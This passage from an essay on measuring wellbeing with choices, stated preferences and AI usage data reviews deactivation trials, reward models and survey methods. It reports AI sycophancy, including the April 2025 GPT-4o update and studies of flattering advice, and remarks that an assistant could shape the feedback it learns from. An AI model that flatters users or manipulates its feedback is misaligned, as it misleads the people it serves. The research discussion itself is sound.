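| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when others have also had an offer to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's benefit from using the platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the benefit from staying off it. Set *u*(0, 0), life without the platform, at zero. Then

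value of staying on, given that others do = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the platform's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

The two values are equal if other people's use doesn't affect someone who stays off. If being the only one off TikTok is unpleasant, *u*(0, *X*) is negative and the first value exceeds the second. Assuming that only use on campus affects the student, the TikTok averages give 55 = −24 − *u*(0, *X*), so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. Compared with nobody on campus using TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. When they asked students why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

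Students can be caught in the trap without being impulsive, misinformed or inconsistent, because it is rational to refuse to leave alone while wanting everyone to leave together. Correcting their choices for error therefore would not reveal the problem. A learner that observes one user at a time would see only the choice to stay. It would record TikTok as a benefit worth $55 a month, even for a user who would pay for everyone to leave together.

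The students might have disliked technology companies, or the questions might have pushed everyone towards negative answers. To check, the economists put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps, which presumably do little harm to people who don't use them. Those users placed a clearly positive value on the apps' existence.

The sample is the main limitation. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who value a platform highly are more likely to refuse. Even so, 39% of those who refused in the Instagram study said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Participants in that study thought the mass deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, so they may have given that question less thought than one with a certain payment. The experiment shows what students would choose for everyone but doesn't measure how they would feel afterwards.

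### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted to see

Ranking algorithms also learn from what people click on, reply to and linger over once they are on a platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked this evidence against the stated preferences of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each user, together with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people cannot explain the results.

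Overall, users preferred the algorithm's choices, but only by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, and they made readers angrier by 0.37 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. So the algorithm raised use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less than the chronological ones. An average over all tweets would have hidden this, because it slightly favored the algorithm.

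Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by users' answers. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may therefore endorse, on reflection, a feed that leaves them more comfortable but worse informed.

The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants judged every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past most tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit measured wellbeing only through the feelings each tweet aroused, so it shows a conflict between engagement and stated preference but not whether either feed left anyone better off.

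### Giving up AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the first large deactivation trial with an AI assistant, which tested whether people miss out on something when ChatGPT does their everyday tasks. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American users to stop using AI assistants, some for fourteen days and others for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked the users' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical work, and only about 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

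Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.03). People in the fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact and social support, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Their working time did not change noticeably. If asking other people for help explains the difference in loneliness, then part of the harm of using an assistant is that it replaces some of these conversations. A log of the user's chats would contain useful answers about recipes and spreadsheets but no record of the conversations they replaced.

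Mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not improve detectably. This is weak evidence that giving up AI has no effect on them, because Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 SD, five times the Facebook effect on mood, and could have missed smaller ones. Whether the participants were better off depends partly on the theory of wellbeing. Someone who counts friendship as good in itself could count the extra time with other people as a benefit, while a hedonist would want evidence that the participants felt better.

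Uneven dropout is the most serious weakness. About 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were the most likely to leave, their absence would make the fourteen-day group look better than it was. Reweighting the data for dropout produced similar estimates, but it can correct only for recorded differences. The loneliness result is also so close to the usual threshold for statistical significance that a strict correction for just two outcomes would make it non-significant. Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes people whose jobs depend on it.

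Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Its members said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference.

### Following an assistant's advice

Users can also show that they trust an assistant by following its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative British sample of 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a comparison group had a casual conversation. Of those who received advice, 75% later said they had followed it. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But two weeks later, the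 people who had received advice reported no higher wellbeing than the comparison group.

For the user who is thinking of quitting her job, this means her resignation would be poor evidence that the assistant had advised her well, though it wouldn't be evidence of bad advice either. Two weeks is too short to judge a career change, and good advice to some people could cancel out bad advice to others in the average. Participants also reported their own compliance, and some may have claimed to follow advice they had only thought about. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the result may not apply to the advice people now receive.

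A conversation with an AI system can improve wellbeing, at least when that is its purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several universities in which students' positive mood improved relative to a control group when they had access to an app called Flourish. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Without the control group, a learner would have attributed the whole decline to the app, though much of it would have happened anyway as students made friends.

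Use can also change what people want without making them better off. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, it asked them whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The chatbot's emotional support was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. A user who increasingly turns to an assistant with her problems may therefore be doing so more out of habit than because it helps her.

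### When payments and survey answers disagree

All three deactivation experiments also tested whether heavier users gained more from stopping. None found a reliable difference, although measurement error in reported use could have hidden one. Minutes of use are therefore a poor guide to a product's benefit and, so far, to its harm. Deactivation also compares ordinary use with none, while a company or an AI learner usually has to decide about something smaller, such as whether to make a session ten minutes longer. The first ten minutes on Facebook might help someone and the last ten might harm them, but a study of quitting would measure only the net effect.

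These experiments check behaviour against self-reports. When people demand $100 to leave Facebook and then report feeling better without it, at least one of the two is misleading as a measure of their wellbeing, but the experiment cannot show which. Allcott and colleagues do not settle the question.

One reason to trust the payments is that people care about more than their mood. In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook scored 0.19 SD lower on an index of news knowledge, and some missed being able to post for family birthdays or take part in online groups. A person might knowingly accept a little more anxiety to keep up with the news and with other people, and according to a desire theory, that could be the right choice for her.

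But the sum people wanted for the second four weeks jumped when they learned that they would receive $102 for the first four. Some explained that eight weeks away would be much harder to arrange than four, but Allcott and colleagues think the offer itself also raised their answers. If so, the sums are a less reliable measure of benefit.

Survey answers also have a weakness, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, participants who suspected the researchers of wanting to show that Facebook is bad for people had much the same results as everyone else. This makes it less likely that people answered to please the researchers, but those who have gone a month without Facebook may also expect to feel better, or want to believe the effort was worthwhile. A learner faced with this conflict needs a reason from outside the experiment to trust the survey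 answers, such as evidence that they predict people's later health or behaviour.

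## Approval ratings and usage records from AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have large amounts of data on which answers raters choose, which answers users mark thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and how often people return. They rarely ask users how their lives are going or pay them to stay away. Raters' choices and users' clicks can be used directly in training, so it matters what they are evidence of.

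### How comparisons become a reward model

Suppose the user with the well-paid job writes that she will resign tomorrow. The assistant drafts two answers. In one it congratulates her on her courage, and in the other it asks how long her savings would last. A rater who has never met her picks the answer that seems better.

After collecting many such clicks, engineers fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, *r*. They usually assume that

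probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

which is the noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two answers. Fitting adjusts the network until the recorded clicks are as probable as possible. If 80% of raters prefer the congratulations, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. The assistant then practises. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No person reads most of these answers.

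Only differences between scores affect the fit, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted clicks. The scale therefore has no meaningful zero. The reward model can rank the congratulations above the question about savings, but its scores cannot show that both left the user worse off, or that she would have been better off calling a friend. If assistants make people lonelier by replacing such calls, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests, comparisons between two answers will not detect that harm.

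The scores also reflect how many raters prefer an answer, regardless of how much the difference matters. If seven raters in ten slightly prefer the congratulations, that answer scores about 0.85 higher, even if the question about savings would have kept the other three from financial ruin.

A rater's click is evidence that one answer looked better to one person at one moment. It doesn't meet Hausman's conditions for treating a preference as evidence of benefit, because the rater has no stake in the user's life and knows only what the user typed. A thumbs-up from the user is better evidence in one respect, because the user is judging advice about her own life. But she clicks before she knows how the advice turned out, and many users never click.

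### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Agreement or praise that the facts do not justify is called sycophancy. OpenAI published an account of the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

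A small increase in the weight on thumbs ratings can make training favor flattering answers over frank ones, even if the main signal stays the same. In a made-up example, the total reward is the main score plus *w* times the thumbs score. A frank answer has a main score of 1.0 and a thumbs score of 0.2, and a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. At *w* = 0.5, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 1.10 to 1.05. At *w* = 0.6, the flattering answer does, 1.14 to 1.12.

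Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. The live trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on users' immediate reactions, as the new reward signal did. If those reactions favoured flattery, flattery would have improved the trial results too.

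OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It also promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so the case is good evidence that the update as a whole went wrong but weaker evidence about how much that data contributed.

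User complaints can also conflict. Anderson and colleagues note that users objected when ChatGPT was too affirming, then objected when a later version seemed cold. They attribute this to giving the assistant a single default role, a compliant concierge, when people want different things at different times.

### Flattering answers and the people who prefer them

The GPT-4o case shows that a company can train a model to flatter users, but it doesn't show how flattery affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested those effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, including in cases that involved deception or breaking the law.

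In three preregistered experiments, a total of 2,405 participants received either sycophantic or more critical answers about a conflict with another person. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single interaction, those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

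The ratings here favoured answers that made people less willing to reconcile, so collecting more ratings would teach the learner to give those answers more confidently. Random noise in the ratings would only slow its learning.

It is less clear how bad this is for the participants. The experiments recorded their intentions just after the conversation and did not track their relationships over the following months. Some participants may have been in the right, and an apology partly benefits the person who receives it. On a hedonist view, someone who feels vindicated has gained something, though the gain may not last if the other person ends the relationship.

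Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for cases where the assistant might undermine users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this risk than to others.

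The pattern reversed, and approval fell below the usual level, when the conversation contained signs that a user had already acted against her own judgement, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Approval stayed high, however, among users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Later feedback may therefore correct earlier feedback when people find out that something went wrong, but people who still believe a falsehood have no reason to withdraw their approval.

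Raters and users also react to tone. Oxford researchers studied Claude usage data through a pilot programme run by Anthropic. In their early results, users tended to react positively when Claude was warm and push back when it disagreed with them. A learner that counted pushback as failure would learn to stop disagreeing, whether or not it was right.

### Usage records matched with surveys

Usage logs have the advantage of not requiring anyone to click on anything. To find out whether usage is related to wellbeing, researchers have matched logs, or users' own accounts of their use, with survey answers.

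*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of this kind, used automated classifiers to analyse millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users about how they saw the product. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that most conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Such signs were common only among a small group of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. A company that tracked only averages could miss harm to this group.

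The MIT team also ran a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. The trial varied whether they typed or spoke, whether the voice was neutral or engaging, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence on the chatbot. Non-personal ones tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users. A learner would need something beyond these two measures to decide whether a little less dependence is worth a little more loneliness.

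People who used ChatGPT for longer each day fared worse. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused this, since lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could compare different kinds of use but couldn't compare users with non-users.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, partners and mentors, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users at the start, who were the platform's best customers by the usual commercial measures, were more likely to still be using it. They had also come to confide in it more and rely on it more for company.

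They also had slightly lower wellbeing. After controlling for initial wellbeing, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between early use and later wellbeing, but they found an indirect one through continued use. Much of this indirect link seemed to involve time with other people. At follow-up, a user one SD higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.15 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of roughly −0.02 SD, less than half the size of the Facebook effect in the 2020 deactivation study.

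The order of events is also uncertain because the researchers measured current use, time with others and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. People who were already becoming unhappy may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot. The wellbeing questionnaire also covers social wellbeing, so part of the link between wellbeing and time with others comes from the questionnaire itself. Finally, 63% of the original sample did not answer the follow-up survey. The estimate could be wrong in either direction if people who quit the platform and recovered, or people who got much worse, were less likely to reply.

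Why people use an assistant may matter more than how much they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after an earlier experiment and asked about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives for using AI, even purely practical ones, reported more problematic use. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. This could interest a company, which can estimate from its logs what people use a product for. But Suh and colleagues took most of their questions from a scale that asks about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so emotional use and problematic use partly overlap by definition.

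Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) is the largest study to compare how much people use AI with how they use it. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and matched their answers with their usage records, and 624 of them responded again in September. Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. On the company's main chat service, minutes of use, active days and number of conversations had almost no relation to any of four wellbeing scores, even among the heaviest users.

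Deliberate use, as opposed to use out of habit, did have one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, gives the correlations:

| Wellbeing score | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. For life satisfaction this share is about 3%, so even deliberateness is a poor predictor of how satisfied any one user is.

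The comparison with minutes is also not entirely fair, because minutes came from Anthropic's records, while deliberateness came from the same survey as the wellbeing scores. Someone in a good mood may describe both her life and her habits favourably, which would produce a correlation even if deliberate use did not improve her wellbeing. Minutes on Claude also leave out time spent with other assistants, and benefits to some people may cancel out harms to others.

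Over the six months, life satisfaction hardly changed, but people's sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that age group said that AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. According to Faisal, Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the decline, and suggested that starting school or a new job in September might have played a part. A comparison group of young people who didn't use AI would have helped test that explanation.

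Only 28% of the March participants answered again. Anthropic also chose whom to survey, wrote its own wellbeing questions and had a stake in the results. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said that using validated questions would have been fairly easy. The sampling is harder to fix. A survey of Claude users leaves out people who stopped using it because it was bad for them, and a company has no obvious way to find them. Studies of other populations can have different results. Faisal cites one led by Harvard researchers in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression, although depression could equally lead people to use AI.

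Like the deactivation trials, these studies give a company little reason to reward or penalise longer use. People's reasons for using an assistant look more promising than how long they use it, but nobody has yet shown that making someone's use more deliberate improves their life.

### Training on delayed outcomes

If immediate approval is misleading, a company could ask people later. Anderson and colleagues propose that assistants that give life advice should learn from what happens in the following days or weeks, such as whether users regret what they did and whether they make progress towards their goals. Users who opted in would answer short follow-up questions. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only after researchers had validated the questions.

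Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, and a rater would probably prefer it. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the likely truth, but raters who judge each answer separately would not mark it down for that.

Late signals make it hard to work out which action caused a result, a problem called credit assignment. If the user regrets resigning six months later, the cause might be the assistant's third reply, its fortieth, her new manager or a fall in house prices. Averaging over many users removes some of this noise, but it requires large samples. Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of a model on one outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, the size of the loneliness effect in the deactivation trial,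 it would need answers from about 1,570 people for each version. If only 28% replied, as in Anthropic's follow-up, it would have to enrol about 5,600 for each.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a usable signal, which require very different amounts of resources. The most resource-intensive method compares whole conversations by how they turned out and trains the model to prefer those that ended in less regret. This avoids assigning credit to each reply but requires collecting data on the outcomes.

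A less resource-intensive method, potential-based shaping, spreads a late reward over earlier steps. Developers train a second model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation, and each reply earns the resulting change in the prediction. For example, if the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after a soothing reply and rises to 0.7 after a searching question, the replies earn −0.1 and +0.3. If the outcome is good, which counts as 1, the last step earns the remaining 0.3. The total is 0.5, the actual outcome minus the first prediction. Because the first prediction is the same whatever the assistant does, the extra rewards speed up learning without changing which course of action is best. The method does not test whether regret was the right basis for the reward.

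There is some reason to doubt that regret is a good measure of wellbeing. In Levitt's coin-toss data, people's belief that they had made the correct decision was only weakly related to their happiness. Regret is close to the opposite of that belief, and people can avoid it by persuading themselves that they chose well. An AI assistant could help persuade them, and so influence the feedback it learns from.

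The easiest option is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as asking the user to consider another person's point of view, or sympathizing without endorsing the user's account of events. These scores are as plentiful as thumbs-up clicks. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would still have to check them against outcomes that matter, so they would still need the outcome data that arrive later.

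Critics can object that following people's lives for months invites surveillance, and that the answers would be sparse and biased. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers, and that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. Current practice is therefore not neutral, but that doesn't resolve the objection about sparse and biased answers. Relying on volunteers may add to the bias, since people who sign up to have an assistant challenge them probably differ from other people.

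A second worry is paternalism, because a company that trains for wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is, and its assistant may then push people towards it. In the proposal, users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The assistant gives brief reasons when it disagrees, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. This prevents most of the coercion, but Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels still steer people. Letting users switch also brings back the problem of conflicting choices, since a user may pick the coach and then switch to the concierge when the coach starts to question her plan.

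### Tests with simulated users

Companies release models too often to run a six-month follow-up on each one, so they need faster tests. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, warn that tests of single sessions miss effects that build up over time. For example, a mention of depressive thoughts may mean little on its own but may be a sign of danger after months of decline. They list simulated users among the ways to study long interactions, alongside trials and field studies.

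ImpactBench measures how a model behaves in simulated conversations, not what happens to people who talk to it. A company can repeat such a test after every update, which might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before release. However, a simulated user who resigns from her job loses no income, and any relief or regret she expresses is generated text. A better score shows that the model does more of what the test's designers count as good behaviour, but it doesn't show that this behaviour helps anyone.

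The same applies to measures of sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance about relationships, and that the improvement carried over to other subjects. Given the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this is probably good for users. Anthropic says that how to measure good guidance remains an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models that score well or badly on sycophancy tests, then ask them months later how their lives were going.

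## Stated preferences about outcomes and lives

Asking people can reveal their preferences about outcomes that nobody sells, that no single person can bring about, or that lie years ahead. A student who stays on TikTok because everyone else does can't choose a campus without it, so Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues had to ask to learn that the average user would pay for a month of such a campus. Asking can also separate things that come together in real life. If the user with the well-paid job resigns, she gives up her salary, her colleagues and her work schedule all at once, so her resignation doesn't show how much each mattered to her. An assistant could ask whether she would do the same work for less money near her family.

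### How economists ask

Economists developed stated-preference methods largely to value things without a market price. A person may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness she will never visit, but her purchases wouldn't show it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes how to measure this willingness in a good survey. Respondents read about a problem and a government plan to solve it. If the plan goes ahead, they will have to pay for it, usually through a tax or a utility bill, and they say whether they are for or against it at a stated cost. Researchers vary the cost at random. If half of the people shown a cost of $30 are in favour, the median person is willing to pay about $30.

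After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson and his colleagues used a survey method called contingent valuation to estimate that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another team valued the area's lost recreation at $4 million. Looking only at visitors' behaviour would have missed nearly all of the value found in the survey.

In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features. An assistant might describe pairs of jobs with different salaries and numbers of free evenings, and fit the user's answers to

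value of a job = *a* × (salary in thousands of dollars) + *b* × (free evenings a week)

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3, then *b*/*a* is 3, so one more free evening is worth as much to her as $3,000 a year.

### Three ways the answers go wrong

People who say they would pay for something don't actually have to pay, so they may overstate how much they want it. Economists call this hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in analyses pooling many studies, estimates of stated values have ranged from 1.2 to 3.13 times the real values. The paper also reviews 57 studies that compared hypothetical choice experiments with more realistic choices. The bias was often negligible for health and common for consumer goods and transport.

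In many of these studies, people overstated how much they would pay in total but were fairly accurate about how they would trade one feature for another. The user may exaggerate how willing she is to take a pay cut and still show correctly that she cares more about free evenings than a short commute. Her answers are probably less reliable when they affect how she sees herself. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated their donations to a wildlife campaign, but a similar experiment with a voucher for private use found no significant bias. One explanation is that people like to see themselves as generous, and imaginary donations let them do so without spending money. The user might similarly overstate how often she would visit her parents.

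Another failure is insensitivity to scope, where people give similar answers about very different amounts. In one well-known survey, shoppers said they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. But the researchers had told them that 2,000 birds was "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 was about 2%, so they may have judged both losses to be minor. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered substantially more to prevent the larger loss.

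People's answers also depend on how a question is framed. As with the coffee mug, people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An assistant could ask the user how much salary she would give up to live near her family, or how large a raise would persuade her to stay away for another year. The second sum would probably be larger, though both questions are about the same year with the same people. People also tend to offer more for a good when it comes first in a series of questions than when it comes later.

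### Hopeless or merely difficult

Economists disagree about whether better surveys can fix these problems. The economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman, discussed earlier) thinks they cannot. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he argues that all three problems have persisted despite two decades of research and that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly".

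Hausman's preferred check on stated-preference surveys is an adding-up test. Researchers ask one group what they would pay to save a stretch of coast, and a second group what they would pay to save another stretch once the first is safe. Together, the two amounts should equal what a third group would pay for both. Hausman expects surveys to fail because all three groups will name similar amounts, as if each were giving a standard donation to a good cause. He would give surveys no weight in public decisions until they routinely pass.

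Carson replies that leaving such goods out of the calculation amounts to valuing them at zero. He also argues that many of the supposed failures appear in ordinary markets, where the gap between buying and selling prices is about as large. Students in one experiment failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza. In thirty tests comparing different amounts of a good, people were willing to pay more for the larger amount. Across 616 comparisons, survey values averaged 0.89 times the values economists inferred from behaviour such as travel spending or house prices, so surveys do not always exaggerate.

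Both men were involved in the original case. Hausman collected Exxon-sponsored research critical of the method in a book, and Carson was principal investigator for the economic part of the government's damage assessment. Later exchanges have not settled the debate. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) answered Hausman but did not claim that the debate was settled in the method's favor. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016) agreed that it was still open, but stressed the limits of current methods.

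Carson's evidence is good enough to reject "hopeless" if the aim is to predict what people would choose, but it is less helpful for measuring wellbeing. If people fail the adding-up test when they buy things in a café as well as when they answer a survey, that is a reason to doubt both purchases and survey answers as evidence. Agreement between survey answers and house prices is reassuring only to the extent that people buy the houses that are good for them. A learner can reasonably use stated preferences to extend choice data to options nobody has offered, and should trust the user's comparisons between options more than the amounts of money she names.

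### Turning trade-offs into an index

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and their co-authors ask people to make trade-offs between aspects of their own lives. They began by criticizing official surveys. Since 2011, Britain's statistics office has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and how worthwhile they find the things they do. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, the economists doubted that these four questions, or any other small set, could measure wellbeing adequately.

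They reason that if someone wanted only happiness, she would never accept less of it in exchange for anything else. If she would accept a little less happiness for better health or more freedom, a question about happiness leaves out something she cares about.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose asking about many aspects of life and adding up the answers:

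index = *M*₁*w*₁ + *M*₂*w*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is a person's rating of the first aspect, say from 0 to 100, and *M*₁ is its marginal utility, meaning how much she values one more point of it compared with a point of something else. In the economics of consumption, prices serve as these weights. Aspects such as family life have no market price, so researchers have to estimate their weights from trade-offs.

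Suppose only two aspects matter to the user, financial security and time with family. The assistant asks her to choose between small improvements. She takes 4 points of family time over 4 points of security, takes 4 points of security over 1 point of family time, and cannot decide between 4 points of security and 2 of family time. A point of family time is therefore worth twice as much to her, and the weights are 1 for security and 2 for family time. If quitting would lower her security from 80 to 70 and raise her family time from 40 to 48, the index changes by

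1 × (−10) + 2 × 8 = +6

With equal weights the change would be −2, so the verdict depends on the weights.

The calculation is most reliable for small changes, because the weights shift as a life changes. For example, ten points of security matter more to someone who is nearly broke. If people prefer a balanced mix of aspects to extremes, a fall in the index means the person is worse off, however large the change, but if the index rises after a large change, the person could be better or worse off. So the +6 would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the user should quit.

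### What people want

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, applied the method to 126 aspects of life. They collected more than a million choices from 3,358 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents first rated each aspect of their lives over the past year on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from their own ratings, such as an increase in one aspect from 58 to 62 or a different increase in another.

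Real answers are inconsistent, so the economists assumed that

probability of choosing aspect 1 = Φ( (ln(*M*₁/*M*₂) + ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)) ÷ σ )

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the sizes of the two changes, σ measures how erratic the person's answers are, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the user values family time twice as much as security and σ is 1, she takes 4 points of family time over 4 points of security about 76% of the time. When the offer is 2 points against 4, she picks each half the time.

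The main estimates come from the 896 people who answered questions about all 126 aspects, making about 640 choices each. Family, money and health came out on top. The economists also had software group the aspects by the meaning of their descriptions, with these results for some of the groups:

| Group of aspects | Value of one more point (typical aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and wellbeing | 4.17 |
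| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

A point of life satisfaction was worth about 2 on this scale, and the other standard survey questions had similar values. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67. That figure depends on a model that links many smaller comparisons, because no change offered to parents exceeded 8 points.

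The ranking of the aspects is more reliable than their exact weights. It hardly changed when Benjamin and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations instead of points. Respondents might have wanted to look like devoted parents, but the embarrassment of admitting to wanting an aspect explained only 15% of the variation in the weights. The weights also closely matched answers to direct questions, with a correlation of 0.93 for a question about how much people would give up to get more of each aspect. This match is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy, because the same pool of people answered both sets of questions and neither set involved a real choice.

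On the direct questions, ratings of importance rose in step with the logarithm of the weights. On the question about giving things up, an aspect rated one standard deviation higher had a weight about seven times as large. An assistant that asked users what is important and used their ratings as weights would therefore greatly understate the differences between what matters most to them and what matters least.

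### Does a single question leave out wellbeing?

The low weight on life satisfaction is the best evidence that single questions are incomplete, but it has another possible explanation. Respondents had to imagine their life satisfaction rising while everything else stayed the same. Satisfaction is supposed to be a judgement about everything else, so a rise without a cause may have seemed odd or worthless. A defender of the life satisfaction question could add that it already covers events such as a child's recovery, because they make a parent more satisfied.

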